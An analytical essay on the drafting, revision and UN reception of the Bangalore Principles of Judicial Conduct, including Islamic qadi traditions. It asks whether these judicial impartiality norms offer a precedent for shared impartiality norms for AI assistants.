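# The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct as a Precedent for Universal AI Norms

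## What the Bangalore Principles say and what they might show about AI

The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct are an international statement of ethics for judges. They rest on six values: independence, impartiality, integrity, propriety, equality, and competence and diligence. Senior judges from common-law countries agreed a draft in Bangalore, India, in 2001, and judges mainly from civil-law countries revised it at The Hague in 2002. In 2006 the UN Economic and Social Council invited states to use the Principles. According to the Judicial Integrity Group's *History*, the judges who began the work saw an urgent need for a "universally acceptable statement of judicial standards". In 2007 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published a guide to the text, the *Commentary on the Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct*. In its preface, the group's chairman, Christopher Weeramantry,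 reported that some states had adopted the Principles and others had modelled their own on them.

People in many countries now ask the same few AI assistants about issues on which nations, religions and parties disagree, and it is unclear whether one standard of fair treatment can serve them all. Judges faced a version of this problem earlier and produced the Bangalore Principles. Whether we can learn much about AI from their success depends on what they agreed to.

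### Some legal terms

Common law is the legal tradition of England and its former colonies. Past judgments bind later courts, and judges usually come from legal practice, often after decades of it. Civil law is the tradition of continental Europe and the countries that followed it, such as Brazil and Egypt. It is built on codes, and most of its judges are career judges who have never represented a client. The difference matters for ethics because former advocates, unlike most career judges, have former clients and partners and perhaps a record of public argument.

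The Bangalore Principles are soft law, meaning that they guide states and institutions without legally binding them. States do not join them as they would a treaty, which creates obligations for every state that joins. For example, 160 states had joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees a hearing before an impartial tribunal, by July 2007. The 2006 resolution, which opens UNODC's *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct* (2018), is mild even for soft law. In it the Council "invites" states to "encourage" their judiciaries to "take into consideration" the Principles when they write or review their own rules, and only in a way consistent with domestic law. Under the preamble, the Principles supplement the rules that already bind judges and do not "derogate" from them, so a judge must still follow a national rule that conflicts with a Principle.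 The Principles have force only if a national judiciary writes them into its own code and enforces it.

### Six values in three layers

Each value in the text, such as "impartiality", is followed by a principle, which explains in a sentence or two what the value requires, and then by applications, which are numbered rules of conduct. Of the 41 rules, 16 fall under propriety, the value concerned with how a judge's conduct looks to other people.

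| Value | Principle | One of its applications |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Independence is a "prerequisite" for the rule of law and a basic safeguard of fair trials; judges must uphold it personally and for the judiciary as an institution. | A judge must be independent of other judges in decisions that are the judge's own to make (1.4). |
| Impartiality | "Impartiality is essential to the proper discharge of the judicial office", in the process as well as in the decision. | A judge must act "without favour, bias or prejudice" (2.1). |
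| Integrity | "Integrity is essential to the proper discharge of the judicial office." | A judge's conduct must be above reproach to a reasonable observer (3.1). |
| Propriety | "Propriety, and the appearance of propriety, are essential" to everything a judge does. | A judge may not practise law while in office (4.12). |
| Equality | "Ensuring equality of treatment to all before the courts" is essential to the office. | A judge may not show bias on irrelevant grounds such as race, sex, religion or caste (5.2). |
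| Competence and diligence | "Competence and diligence are prerequisites to the due performance of judicial office." | A judge must keep up with developments in international law, including human rights (6.4). |

The six principles in the middle column contain little beyond the claim that each value is "essential" or a "prerequisite". It is hard to imagine a judge anywhere refusing to sign them. If the agreement has much content, most of it must be in the rules.

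UNODC's Commentary distinguishes impartiality, a judge's state of mind towards the issues and parties in a particular case, from independence, which is freedom from outside control, above all by the government. Independence does not guarantee impartiality, since a judge free from government control may still favour a relative. But it is necessary, because a judge who takes orders from a minister cannot be impartial in any institutional sense, however fair-minded in private.

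### Impartiality, from the general sentence to the recusal rule

The principles list five applications of impartiality. Rule 2.1 requires judges to avoid favour, bias and prejudice. Rule 2.2 requires them to behave, in and out of court, in a way that maintains the confidence of the public, lawyers and litigants in the judiciary. Under rule 2.3, judges should arrange their affairs so that they rarely have to withdraw from a case, which may mean selling shares in a company that often appears before them. Rule 2.4 restricts comment on cases that are pending or could arise. UNODC gives the example of a judge who announces that he or she will send everyone convicted of a particular offence to prison. A defendant charged with that offence could usually have the judge removed from the case for having already decided the sentence.

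Rule 2.5 is the most exact of the five. It concerns recusal, a judge's withdrawal from a case because of actual or apparent bias, for which the drafters used the word "disqualification". Judges must withdraw if they cannot decide the matter impartially. They must also withdraw if "it may appear to a reasonable observer" that they cannot. Three examples follow, which the drafters did not mean as a complete list:

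- the judge has actual bias about a party, or personal knowledge of disputed facts;
- the judge earlier acted as a lawyer in the matter, or was a material witness in it;
- the judge or someone in the judge's family has an economic interest in how the case ends.

The Judicial Group on Strengthening Judicial Integrity's *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct 2002* (2002) even defines "family", which covers a spouse or domestic partner, children and their spouses, and any other close relative, companion or employee who lives in the judge's household. A judge who ought to withdraw may still stay on a case if no other tribunal can take it, or if delay could cause a serious miscarriage of justice. Lawyers call this exception the doctrine of necessity, and it comes up mainly in final courts with few judges.

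The Commentary makes the impartiality rule still more specific by applying it to financial interests, to the point where a court clerk could check compliance. UNODC advises that owning one per cent or less of a publicly held company's stock does not usually disqualify a judge from that company's cases, but even a small holding may do so if the case threatens the company's survival. A judge with an ordinary account at a bank can hear a case in which the bank is a party.

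Rule 2.5 relies heavily on the reasonable observer, an imagined person, fair-minded and informed, whose view decides whether a judge appears partial. Neither public opinion nor the litigant's feelings settle the question. According to the Commentary, an accused person's fears are important, but the test is whether they are objectively justified. There are good reasons to rely on an imagined observer rather than the judge: nobody can inspect a judge's mind, judges may be biased without knowing it, and public confidence can suffer even when the judge has done nothing wrong. UNODC accepts that, because of this last reason, a judge who is in fact impartial may still have to withdraw from the case.

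On this account, an impartial judge may have opinions, but must not have a mind closed to the evidence or reasonably appear to have one. A general view about a legal or social question does not disqualify a judge, even if it is directly relevant to the case. The Commentary quotes a US Supreme Court remark that a judge whose mind was a blank slate would show "lack of qualification, not lack of bias". A litigant ordinarily cannot object to a judge's religion, ethnic origin, gender or age as such. But a judge can be disqualified for a close friendship with a party, or for having once rejected a witness's evidence so harshly that the witness could hardly expect a fair hearing the next time.

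Rule 2.5 is exact, but it still leaves room for disagreement. Courts have set different thresholds for apparent bias, from "a high probability" down to "a reasonable suspicion", so two courts could both follow the rule sincerely and reach opposite results on the same facts. UNODC describes the six values as "fundamental and universal" but concedes that their applications may need adapting to each jurisdiction. The claim to universality is therefore strongest for the six values, which leave less to disagree about than the detailed rules.

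### From judges to AI assistants

In this report, an AI assistant is a general-purpose system that answers questions and does tasks for the public. A few companies run the most popular ones. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). No court has ever served that many people in a week. A student in Delhi and a student in Lahore can ask the same assistant about Kashmir, and how fairly it answers affects them both.

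The developers write those habits down, at least as intentions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists objectivity among the defaults that users can override only by explicit instruction. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values that Anthropic intends for its assistant, Claude. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth. Not everyone accepts that such a document can represent the world. A critic in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, calls Anthropic's constitution "aggressively 'WEIRD'", an acronym for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

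The Bangalore Principles look like a reply to this sort of criticism. If judges from very different places could settle on common norms of impartiality, perhaps AI developers and their critics can too. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Judges from different legal traditions agreed on a set of shared values.
2. Those values guide how judges behave in practice.
3. An AI assistant resembles a judge in the respects that matter for impartiality.
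4. Therefore one set of impartiality norms could serve AI assistants everywhere.

Even if the three premises hold, this argument from precedent makes its conclusion more credible but falls well short of proving it. Step 4 uses "could", which makes it a weaker claim than "should" would. The premises also need quite different evidence. Premise 1 is a historical claim about who took part, what they already had in common, and how much they left open. Premise 2 is a causal claim, which signatures do not support. It needs evidence that judges with such a code act differently from judges without one.

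The argument depends heavily on premise 3, the analogy between judges and AI assistants. The Principles define a judge as "any person exercising judicial power", so they do not cover AI assistants and can have implications for them only by analogy. Parts of the comparison work well. Users cannot easily see why an assistant answered as it did, just as litigants cannot see into a judge's mind, which is a reason to care about how an assistant's conduct would look to a fair-minded outsider. The rule on economic interest applies almost directly to an assistant asked about its maker or its maker's competitors.

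Recusal is harder to apply to an AI assistant. When a judge withdraws, a colleague takes the case and the parties still get a decision, but an assistant that declines to answer may leave the user without an answer. The reasonable observer is even harder to apply. In the Commentary, this observer "represents society", and for a court it is usually clear which society that is. It is not clear for an assistant that answers users in both Delhi and Lahore, because an informed, fair-minded person in one city might see bias in an answer that an equally fair-minded person in the other found balanced.

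Step 4 is also ambiguous, as the three layers help to show. "One set of impartiality norms" might mean a shared value, in which case the conclusion is easy to accept but not very useful, because a developer can profess impartiality and still train its system in almost any direction. It might instead mean shared rules, as specific as 2.5, on when an assistant should decline, disclose an interest or present more than one side. Such rules would be useful, but agreement on the word "impartiality" is weak evidence that people could agree on them.

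There are four competing views of the argument. The most favourable is that all cultures share the idea of an impartial judge. This supports premise 1, because the 2002 agreement would then have recognised something the traditions already had in common. A more sceptical view is that people agree only on general values. This counts against premise 2, because people who accept the same value can still act on it in opposite ways. Others dispute premise 1 because they think the norms were exported, and they take the signatures as a sign of common-law influence rather than independent agreement. The fourth view is an objection to premise 3. It holds that an AI assistant lacks the home jurisdiction a judge has, meaning a national legal order that supplies authority, law to apply and a body to answer to.

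## How the text was written and revised, 2000 to 2007

The Bangalore Principles began as an anti-corruption project. By the late 1990s, surveys and government inquiries in many countries had found that people were losing faith in their courts, mainly because they thought the judges were corrupt. In October 1999, more than 160 judges, lawyers, officials and activists discussed the problem at a workshop in Durban, South Africa. According to the Judicial Integrity Group, the clearest message was that judges should become more accountable without becoming less independent. Nihal Jayawickrama and Jeremy Pope, both of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, then took the idea to eight chief justices, four from Africa and four from Asia.

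The organisers chose all eight judges from the common-law world. They knew that legal traditions differ, so they began with judges who applied different laws but shared a "common judicial tradition". This made a first agreement easier to reach. But it also meant that judges from all other traditions would come in later, as reviewers of a finished draft, and reviewers have less influence than authors because the authors have already chosen which questions to address.

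### Vienna and Bangalore

The group first met in Vienna on 15 and 16 April 2000, at the invitation of the UN Centre for International Crime Prevention, now part of UNODC. The judges came from Bangladesh, the Indian state of Karnataka, Nepal, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. Christopher Weeramantry, a Sri Lankan who was then Vice-President of the International Court of Justice, chaired the meeting, and Michael Kirby of the High Court of Australia was rapporteur.

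In Vienna they asked Jayawickrama, a former attorney-general of Sri Lanka, to compare existing codes of conduct, and wrote no rules at that meeting. He was to separate recurring considerations from those that appeared in only some codes and might not suit every country. He worked from 21 national codes and guidelines, most of them from common-law countries, and eight regional or international instruments. One of the eight was the UN's Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary of 1985, which covers how states should protect judges but has little on how judges should behave.

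This is a sensible way to write a code, but it is weak evidence of universal agreement. Anyone who looks for similarities among a set of codes will find some, and how much they prove depends on how independently the codes were written.

The judges met again in Bangalore from 24 to 26 February 2001, joined by the Chief Justice of Sri Lanka. They worked through Jayawickrama's text, reorganised some of its concepts, added others and adopted the result as the Bangalore Draft. The discussion in the Judicial Integrity Group's *The Record of the Second Meeting of the Judicial Group* (2001) is mostly harmonious, but the chief justices of Nepal and Karnataka "insisted" on an explicit statement that judges must continue to obey any code that already binds them at home. Even among common-law judges, then, an international text was acceptable only if it did not override existing domestic codes.

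P. N. Bhagwati, a former Chief Justice of India, warned the meeting that civil-law judges sometimes approached judicial organisation and conduct differently. The group agreed that its draft could not become a "duly authenticated" international code until judges from other traditions had examined it.

### Consultation and the European judges

Over the next twenty months the group circulated the Draft widely. The group reports that chief justices and senior judges from over 75 countries attended conferences and meetings where it was discussed, though attendance does not show that they agreed with it. The American Bar Association's offices in Central and Eastern Europe had the Draft translated into the languages of eight countries and territories, including Albania and Slovakia, and collected comments from judges, judges' associations and senior courts there.

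The most detailed criticism came from a working party of the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the governments of the Council of Europe on judicial matters. The working party's eleven members met in Strasbourg on 18 June 2002. All but the chair, Lord Justice Mance of the United Kingdom, came from outside the common-law tradition. They stressed that they could not speak for the full CCJE.

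Their comments, printed in the Consultative Council of European Judges' *Report of the 3rd meeting* (2002), are probably the best evidence of how civil-law judges viewed a common-law draft. They generally approved of the rules on equality, integrity and competence, and called the general principle of impartiality and most of its rules "unexceptionable". They called propriety "unquestionably the most contentious area" and objected to the amount of detail as well as to particular rules, including three that were later removed. The Draft barred judges from acting as trustees outside their own families, and the working party asked, "Why is it necessary?" It did not accept the Draft's strict limits on raising money for charity as an international standard. It also questioned why judges needed a special rule requiring them to pay their taxes when they had a general duty to obey the law.

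This supports the first premise of the argument from precedent, that judges from different traditions agreed on shared values. The European judges could have said that the Draft's idea of impartiality was foreign to them, but they did not. Their disagreements with the Draft were mostly about how much of a judge's life a common text should regulate and how it should be enforced.

### Who sat at The Hague

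The organisers revised the Draft in light of these comments and some newer codes, including those of China, Australia and the Macedonian judges' association. On 25 and 26 November 2002 they presented it to a round table at the Peace Palace in The Hague. Weeramantry chaired the meeting, and the nine participating judges came from Brazil, the Czech Republic, Egypt, France, Mexico, Mozambique, the Netherlands, Norway and the Philippines. Six headed a supreme or constitutional court. The Philippines was an odd choice for a meeting meant to represent traditions outside the common law, because Philippine law mixes Spanish and American elements and the country's codes of judicial conduct were already among the Draft's sources.

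Eight judges of the International Court of Justice joined the first session, which was reserved for the title, structure, preamble and choice of values. Three of them came from the United Kingdom, the United States and Sierra Leone, so the civil-law review included some judges from common-law countries.

Many large legal systems had no national judge at the meeting. Germany's chief justice had accepted an invitation but could not attend. Nobody came from the courts of China, Russia, Japan or Indonesia, or from those of Saudi Arabia or Iran, which apply Islamic law to far more subjects than Egyptian courts do. The drafters had read China's code, but no Chinese judge was there to explain how it worked or object to what they took from it.

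About twenty judges, not counting guests and observers, agreed on the text at the two meetings in Bangalore and The Hague. They came from several continents and more than one legal tradition, but their agreement does not clearly amount to agreement among the world's legal traditions.

### The 59 amendments

The Judicial Integrity Group's *The Summary Record of the Round-Table Meeting of Chief Justices* (2002) lists 59 amendments to the Bangalore Draft, with most of the old wording in footnotes. The judges argued about fewer than 59 changes. Thirteen amendments only renumber a paragraph, and the provisional agenda allowed eleven and a half hours for everything, or about twelve minutes an amendment. The meeting papers also included a "Draft Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct", so somebody had apparently written a revised text under the new title before the meeting began. Amendment 54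 would replace the rule on order in the courtroom with a second copy of the rule on prejudice by lawyers, an error the final text does not repeat.

The Draft had 63 numbered rules and the Principles have 41. Some rules were merged, as when three paragraphs on recusal became one, but much of the reduction came from deleting material, including a detailed ban on party politics. The number of rules on propriety alone fell from 24 to 16. Covering less was part of the reason the agreement could include more traditions. The Judicial Integrity Group later recalled "significant agreement" at The Hague about the core values and several amendments to their application, which is consistent with these changes.

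The main structural changes are easiest to see side by side.

| Feature | Bangalore Draft (2001) | Bangalore Principles (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Code of Judicial Conduct" | "Principles of Judicial Conduct" |
| Heading for the numbered rules | "Code" | "Application" |
| Order of the values | Propriety, independence, integrity, impartiality, equality, competence and diligence, accountability | Independence, impartiality, integrity, propriety, equality, competence and diligence |
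| Accountability | A seventh value, with six rules on complaints, discipline and promotion of the code | One paragraph telling national judiciaries to adopt "effective measures" if they have none |
| Preamble, on public support | Public acceptance of the judiciary's moral authority and integrity is "the real source of judicial power" | Public confidence is "of the utmost importance in a modern democratic society" |

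The working party wanted to avoid the word "code" because of its "prescriptive and exhaustive connotations". In a civil-law country, a code is normally a complete and binding statement of the law on its subject, so a judge there might conclude that whatever the Draft did not forbid was allowed. The Hague judges removed the word throughout, and the Draft Code became the Bangalore Principles. The judges also considered and rejected "rules" and "commentary" as headings for the numbered paragraphs before settling on "application".

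The rules did not become much gentler, and a few became stricter. About three-quarters of them begin "A judge shall". The Draft required judges to "strive to be aware" of diversity in society, while the Principles require them to be aware of it. The Draft also required judges to avoid letting lawyers receive clients at the judge's home where this might look improper, and the Principles forbid it outright.

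The Draft listed propriety first among its values. The working party thought independence and impartiality were the fundamental principles and should come first, and the Hague judges agreed. The judges also followed the working party's advice to keep integrity and propriety together.

The Hague judges did not follow the working party on equality, which they left fifth, behind propriety, without recording a reason. The working party had wanted it third, directly after impartiality, because it saw the two as linked. It argued that impartial judges need to notice differences in ethnic origin, gender and disability, because these affect how people behave in court, and a judge who disregards them may misread a witness and decide the case unfairly. The order of the values has no legal effect, since no rule in the text gives an earlier value priority over a later one. But the Hague record uses the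 verb "re-prioritize" for the change, so the participants seem to have thought the order mattered.

The most surprising change was the removal of accountability as a value, because the project had been started to address a lack of accountability. Weeramantry had opened the Hague meeting by observing that no international instrument yet required judges to be accountable for their conduct. Accountability, the Draft's seventh value, called for institutions that could hear complaints against judges credibly and openly while protecting judges from baseless accusations.

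The working party objected that these provisions were about disciplinary systems and had little to do with how judges behave. It also feared that the repeated phrase "the implementation of this Code" implied that any breach would justify a complaint or disciplinary step. In its view, a breach might be relevant to discipline but should not lead to it automatically.

The Hague judges deleted the accountability value and its six rules, but under the new preamble the Principles "presuppose" that judges answer to independent and impartial institutions. They also kept a description of the text as a "framework for regulating judicial conduct", although the working party had asked them to cut very similar words. The document thus assumed accountability instead of requiring it. This makes little difference where suitable institutions already exist, but in a country without them, a judge can break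 every rule in the document and face no consequences.

The working party had reservations about the recital (an introductory statement in the preamble) on the "real source" of judicial power. It called the recital philosophical or sociological and pointed out that in most civil-law countries judicial power has a much more obvious source, a constitution. It added that stressing judges' dependence on general acceptance could sometimes "even be dangerous". If a court's power comes from public acceptance, a government that can turn the public against the court can claim that the court has lost its authority.

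The Hague judges adopted the working party's replacement sentence, adding only "moral" before "authority". The new recital describes public confidence as very important, but not as the source of judicial power, so judges who disagree about where their power comes from can all accept the wording.

The disagreement returned in 2007, when governments could propose revisions. One proposal would have made judges independent of society "and subject to the people's power". According to the Judicial Integrity Group's *The Record of the Fifth Meeting of the Judicial Group* (2007), the group recalled the European objection and rejected the proposal. One member feared that service to the people could be debased into service to "populist causes", or to the people's will as the executive alone interpreted it.

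Other amendments show that the civil-law judges had real influence. The working party had found the section on independence "surprisingly weak", and the Hague meeting added a rule that judges must be free, and appear free, from improper influence by the executive and legislature. A phrase on training for judges comes nearly word for word from Strasbourg, as does the general permission for judges to pursue outside activities that do not harm their work or the dignity of their office. But the meeting did not adopt the working party's proposals to extend the equality rules to prosecutors and police or to cover the media more fully.

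### What the United Nations did with the text

The judges and their UN partners hoped to take the Principles to the General Assembly, which had endorsed the Basic Principles in 1985. At The Hague, Jan van Dijk of the UN crime-prevention centre proposed a careful process in which governments would ask their judiciaries for comments, a group of expert judges would amend the text, and a UN crime congress in 2005 would adopt it and send it to the Assembly. By 2007 the Principles had reached only the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). At every stage, the official wording was more cautious than the supporters' descriptions of it.

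Param Cumaraswamy, the UN Commission on Human Rights' independent expert on judges and lawyers, attached the Principles to his next report to the Commission. In it he asked the Commission to endorse them, "or at least to take note of them" (United Nations, 2003). The Commission took the second option in resolution 2003/43, *Independence and impartiality of the judiciary, jurors and assessors* (2003), which it adopted without a vote on 23 April 2003. According to the Judicial Integrity Group, the Commission "noted" the Principles and "brought" them to the attention of states, UN organs and other organisations "for their consideration".

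Three months later, ECOSOC "took note" of the Commission's resolution in its decision *Independence and impartiality of the judiciary, jurors and assessors* (2003). In the same decision it "endorsed" a three-year extension of Cumaraswamy's mandate, so it was clearly willing to use the stronger verb when it meant it. The headline of a Transparency International press release from that time, *Judges welcome UN endorsement of Judicial Code of Conduct*, is wrong because the Commission had not endorsed the text and the judges at The Hague had taken care to stop calling it a code.

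The next attempt went through the UN Commission on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice, with Nigeria as sponsor. When the commission met in April 2006, delegates asked whether a body made up of representatives of the executive could adopt principles of conduct for judges. The objection was a good one, because under the Principles judges must keep free of improper influence by the executive. The commission adjourned the discussion for two days while Nigeria looked for a compromise. It then adopted an amended resolution without a vote, and Egypt, France, Germany and the Philippines joined as co-sponsors.

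ECOSOC passed this text on 27 July 2006 as resolution 2006/23, which is reproduced in the United Nations' *Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct*. Its main verb, "invites", met the objection by leaving the decision to the judges. The Council also emphasized that the Principles develop and complement the Basic Principles of 1985, and acknowledged the important work of the Judicial Integrity Group. It asked states for their views and any revisions they wanted.

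People have since described this resolution in stronger terms. In its online library, UNODC (2006) describes it as "endorsing" the Principles. *Judicial Conduct in Ireland* (2022), an article in the Irish Judicial Studies Journal, describes both the Commission on Human Rights and ECOSOC as "adopting" them. "Endorsed" is defensible if it means that the Council thought well enough of the text to annex it to a resolution and recommend it for consideration. It does not mean that any state promised to follow the Principles or that national judiciaries had approved them. The lack of a vote is also weak evidence of enthusiasm, since it shows only that no delegation requested one. "Adopted" is misleading because the Council adopted its own resolution, not the Principles.

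According to the United Nations' *Strengthening basic principles of judicial conduct* (2007), only 14 of the UN's 192 member states replied to the invitation to comment. All 14 welcomed the Principles as a useful basis for national rules. Ten reported that their standards already complied, and four that they were reviewing theirs. The group was self-selected, and the states were assessing themselves.

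### The Commentary and its unfinished revision

Six of the 14 states proposed changes. The Judicial Integrity Group considered 17 proposals in Vienna on 28 February 2007 but did not change the text. It left some points to national judiciaries and referred others to the Commentary, which Jayawickrama had been drafting since the group commissioned it in 2005.

One proposal would have extended the ban on practising law to private arbitration and mediation. The Judicial Integrity Group noted that common-law judges do not do such work unless the law expressly allows it, whereas judges of Denmark's highest court did act as private arbitrators. The group therefore left the rule unchanged, which preserved agreement on a common text that a clearer rule would have broken.

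On the next two days the group met government experts to examine the draft Commentary. The United Nations lists 28 states at this meeting, including Russia, Indonesia, Iran and Saudi Arabia, none of which had sent a judge to The Hague. They joined too late to change the Principles themselves. The participants thought it "premature" to amend a text that ECOSOC had "only recently" endorsed. But ECOSOC's resolution committed nobody to the text, and ECOSOC had asked for suggested revisions just seven months earlier. The participants also felt that most of the comments clarified existing points and so belonged in the Commentary.

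The experts and the judges went through the Commentary's 219 paragraphs one by one, making changes and some deletions, partly to ensure that it would work across legal traditions. The group had not shown the experts a chapter on cultural and religious traditions. Some of its members thought the chapter could be divisive, while others regarded those traditions as the source of all ethical values. They compromised by moving the chapter to an appendix.

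Ownership of the work also caused friction between the judges and UNODC. Stuart Gilman of UNODC had held back a report by Jayawickrama because of its references to UNODC, and the judges complained about the meeting dates, the travel arrangements and the lack of tea and coffee. They then recorded that they were an "independent and autonomous body" and agreed that the Commentary would appear as the group's product. UNODC's name on the cover therefore does not mean that governments agreed to the text.

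On 26 July 2007, ECOSOC adopted *Resolution 2007/22* (2007) without a vote, as it had the others. The resolution invited states to "continue to encourage" their judiciaries to consider the Principles. The Council also commended the work on the Commentary before its wording was settled, and looked forward to its "imminent finalization". It asked UNODC to translate and distribute the Commentary, a request also recorded in the UN's catalogue entry for ECOSOC's *Strengthening basic principles of judicial conduct* (2007). UNODC published the 175-page Commentary that September.

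The group has since supplemented the Principles without amending them. In 2010 it adopted a separate set of measures for implementing them, which restored some of the subject matter of the deleted seventh value. In 2016 the UN included the Principles in its compendium of standards and norms on the administration of justice. At a meeting in Berlin in January 2020, the Judicial Integrity Group decided to concentrate on revising the Commentary and to avoid, "if possible", any amendment of the Principles. It discussed papers on judges' use of social media, gender-related integrity issues, recusal, judicial immunities, and whether courage should count as a judicial value.

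That revision does not seem to have appeared. In July 2026, the group's web page on the Commentary published by UNODC still described only the September 2007 edition.

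## The view that all cultures share the idea of an impartial judge

About twenty judges agreed on the Principles, far too few to represent the world's legal traditions unless those traditions already agreed. Christopher Weeramantry, the Judicial Integrity Group's chairman, believed they did. In his preface to UNODC's Commentary, he wrote that the Principles express the highest traditions of judging "as visualized in all cultures and legal systems". If so, it matters little that common-law judges wrote the first draft, or that nobody came to The Hague from the courts of China or Saudi Arabia, because the drafters were only writing down what people in those countries already believed.

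Weeramantry had argued this way for decades. In 1997, when the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia about dams on the Danube, he wrote a separate opinion that traced the idea of sustainable development to, among other things, the ancient irrigation works of Sri Lanka. His method was to show that a principle lawyers thought of as modern and Western had older origins outside the West.

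The Commentary's appendix, "Cultural and religious traditions", does the same for judging in twelve pages. It opens with the claim that every tradition, from the earliest times, has held judges to stricter standards than other people, and then quotes examples. Around 1500 BC the Egyptian king Thutmose III told an official to treat acquaintances and strangers alike. Narada, a Hindu jurist of about AD 400, required the members of a royal court to be impartial towards friend and foe. Leviticus forbids favouring either the poor or the great. In 604 Prince Shotoku of Japan complained that a rich man's suit before a corrupt judge is like a stone flung into water, while a poor man's is like water thrown on a stone.

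The universalist explanation for this agreement is that all societies have disputes, and people will not bring them to a judge who has already taken a side. *La société abbasside au miroir du tribunal* (Tillier 2008) quotes the tenth-century jurist al-Jassas, who asked how a weak man would dare to complain about a powerful one unless he was sure of the judge's impartiality. The appendix uses the Golden Rule to reach a similar conclusion. People who cannot improperly influence a judge would all prefer an impartial one, so they should judge others by the same standard. This leaves out people who can influence the judge, but few of them would publicly defend their preference for a biased one. Societies that had never heard of each other could therefore have arrived at the same ideal.

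### The dispute over the appendix

Some of the judges who met in Vienna in 2007 thought this material was too divisive to publish as a chapter and did not belong in a commentary on judicial ethics, according to the Judicial Integrity Group's *The Record of the Fifth Meeting* (2007). The minutes do not name these judges or give their reasons. Adel Omar Sherif, a deputy chief justice from Egypt, replied that the traditions had more similarities than differences, and that judges needed to understand the past to move into the future. As part of the compromise that made the chapter an appendix, Weeramantry, the chairman, was to mention the importance of these traditions in his preface, which therefore makes the universal claim in his name alone.

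The chapter might have caused trouble because readers would look up their own tradition and see how much space it got. Islamic law takes up more than a third of the appendix. Africa south of Egypt gets less than a page, all of it about one people, the Barotse or Lozi of what is now Zambia. The indigenous peoples of the Americas and the Pacific do not appear.

The appendix also relies on a narrow set of sources. Ten of its 22 footnotes cite Weeramantry's own 1982 book, *An Invitation to the Law*. One cites a book by Nihal Jayawickrama, who drafted the Commentary, two cite a volume that Sherif co-edited, and five cite the same website about Islam. The quotations may all be accurate, but the people making the claim chose them, and they were looking for similarities.

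Several of the quotations do little to support the claim. The appendix calls the Egyptian official a chief justice, but he was the vizier, who ran the king's whole administration. The only Roman entry is a rule that judges must decide by sunset, which concerns speed rather than impartiality. The first biblical quotation, "Who made thee a prince and a judge over us?", has the wrong reference (it is Exodus 2:14, not 1:14), and the speaker is rebuking Moses, who was not a judge, for interfering in a fight. The appendix also quotes two Chinese philosophers. Xunzi is discussing how to weigh proposals in government. Han Fei comes closer, because he wants the law to punish the highest minister like anyone else, but his subject is how a ruler keeps control of a state.

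Even without these, texts from Egypt, India, Israel and the Islamic world all warn judges against favouring one party. The traditions in the appendix are not all independent, since Judaism, Christianity and Islam share many stories and teachings, and Japan took its Buddhism and much of its statecraft from the Asian mainland. The nine headings might represent only three or four separate traditions, but that is still quite a lot of agreement among people who had little contact.

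It is less clear what they agreed on, because two traditions can be similar in different ways. They may share words, as when both condemn partiality. They may share a rule, such as one for what a judge should do when a brother is a party to the case. Or they may share an institution, such as a second judge who can take over that case. The appendix contains many shared words, but the argument from precedent requires shared rules, and rules may not work without suitable institutions.

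### The qadi

Islamic law is a good test of the claim because its jurists wrote so much about judging. The ruler appointed a judge, called a qadi, over a city and its surroundings. The qadi usually heard cases in the main mosque and decided them by Islamic law (Tillier 2022, *Dispute Settlement in the Medieval Islamic East*).

The best-known statement of a qadi's duties is a letter that Muslim tradition attributes to Umar, the second caliph (r. 634–644). In it he tells Abu Musa al-Ashari, his governor in Basra, to treat both litigants as equals in his court and give them equal attention, so that the strong do not expect favours and the weak do not despair of justice.

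Historians have argued for more than a century about whether Umar wrote the letter. Margoliouth's *Omar's Instructions to the Kadi* (1910) traces the earliest surviving copies to ninth-century authors, some two hundred years after Umar, and finds differences between versions of the sort that arise when people pass a text on by word of mouth. Other sceptics objected that the letter mentions *qiyas*, or reasoning by analogy, which jurists defined as a technical term only later. *Risālat al- al-Qaḍāʼ by the Caliph ʻUmar ibn al-Khaṭṭāb’s Letter* (al Mamari and Al Ghunaimi, 2023) defends the letter's authenticity, replying that Arabs used the word before it became technical, and that narrators in Arabia, Iraq, Egypt and the Levant, most of whom never met, handed down much the same instructions. Tillier argues that someone probably produced the letter by rewriting older documents under the Umayyad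 caliphs, who ruled until 750.

The date makes little difference to the universalist. If a later jurist wrote the letter and put Umar's name on it, he presumably chose a principle that his readers already respected. A greater difficulty is that Margoliouth thought several of its rules were Jewish. Al Mamari and Al Ghunaimi report his conclusion that Umar, if he was the author, "must have had a Jewish lawyer at his elbow", and point out that he had no evidence for such an adviser. But if Margoliouth was even partly right, the Jewish and Islamic texts agree because one borrowed from the other, and they should count as one tradition. Jewish scholars in Islamic lands also had judges' manuals of the Muslim kind. *Adab al-Qāḍi*, an article on the virtues that the two literatures share, discusses a fragment that may come from such a manual by the rabbi Samuel ben Hofni, who died in 1013.

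The Muslim manuals, a genre known as *adab al-qadi*, set out detailed procedures for judicial impartiality. Al-Khassaf, who died in 874, wrote that nothing in a judge's speech, gestures or expression should reveal a preference. The litigants had to sit in front of the judge at equal distances, since a seat at his right hand was an honour. When more people came than he could hear in a day, the judge was to sort the complaints into bundles of fifty to a hundred, put a slip of paper for each bundle in a pot, and draw lots to decide the order. Al-Jassas later added that someone else should draw the slips, because the judge might recognise them by touch.

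These rules are at least as exact as the recusal rule in the Principles, and a few have nearly the same content. The tenth-century jurist Ibn al-Qass barred judges from deciding their own cases, or ruling in favour of a business partner in a matter that concerned the partnership. The manuals describe what jurists wanted, and *The Adab al-Qadi in Islamic Law* (1964) warns that judges could rarely have combined all these perfections.

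A qadi was normally the only judge in his district, so he could hardly withdraw in favour of a colleague. Tillier (2017), in *Qadis and Their Social Networks*, describes al-Makhzumi, a judge in Basra who had to decide a suit brought by a man he had once served as legal adviser. Under rule 2.5 of the Principles, he would probably have had to withdraw. Al-Makhzumi recognised the problem but could not withdraw, and he prayed that the caliph would dismiss him before he had to give judgment.

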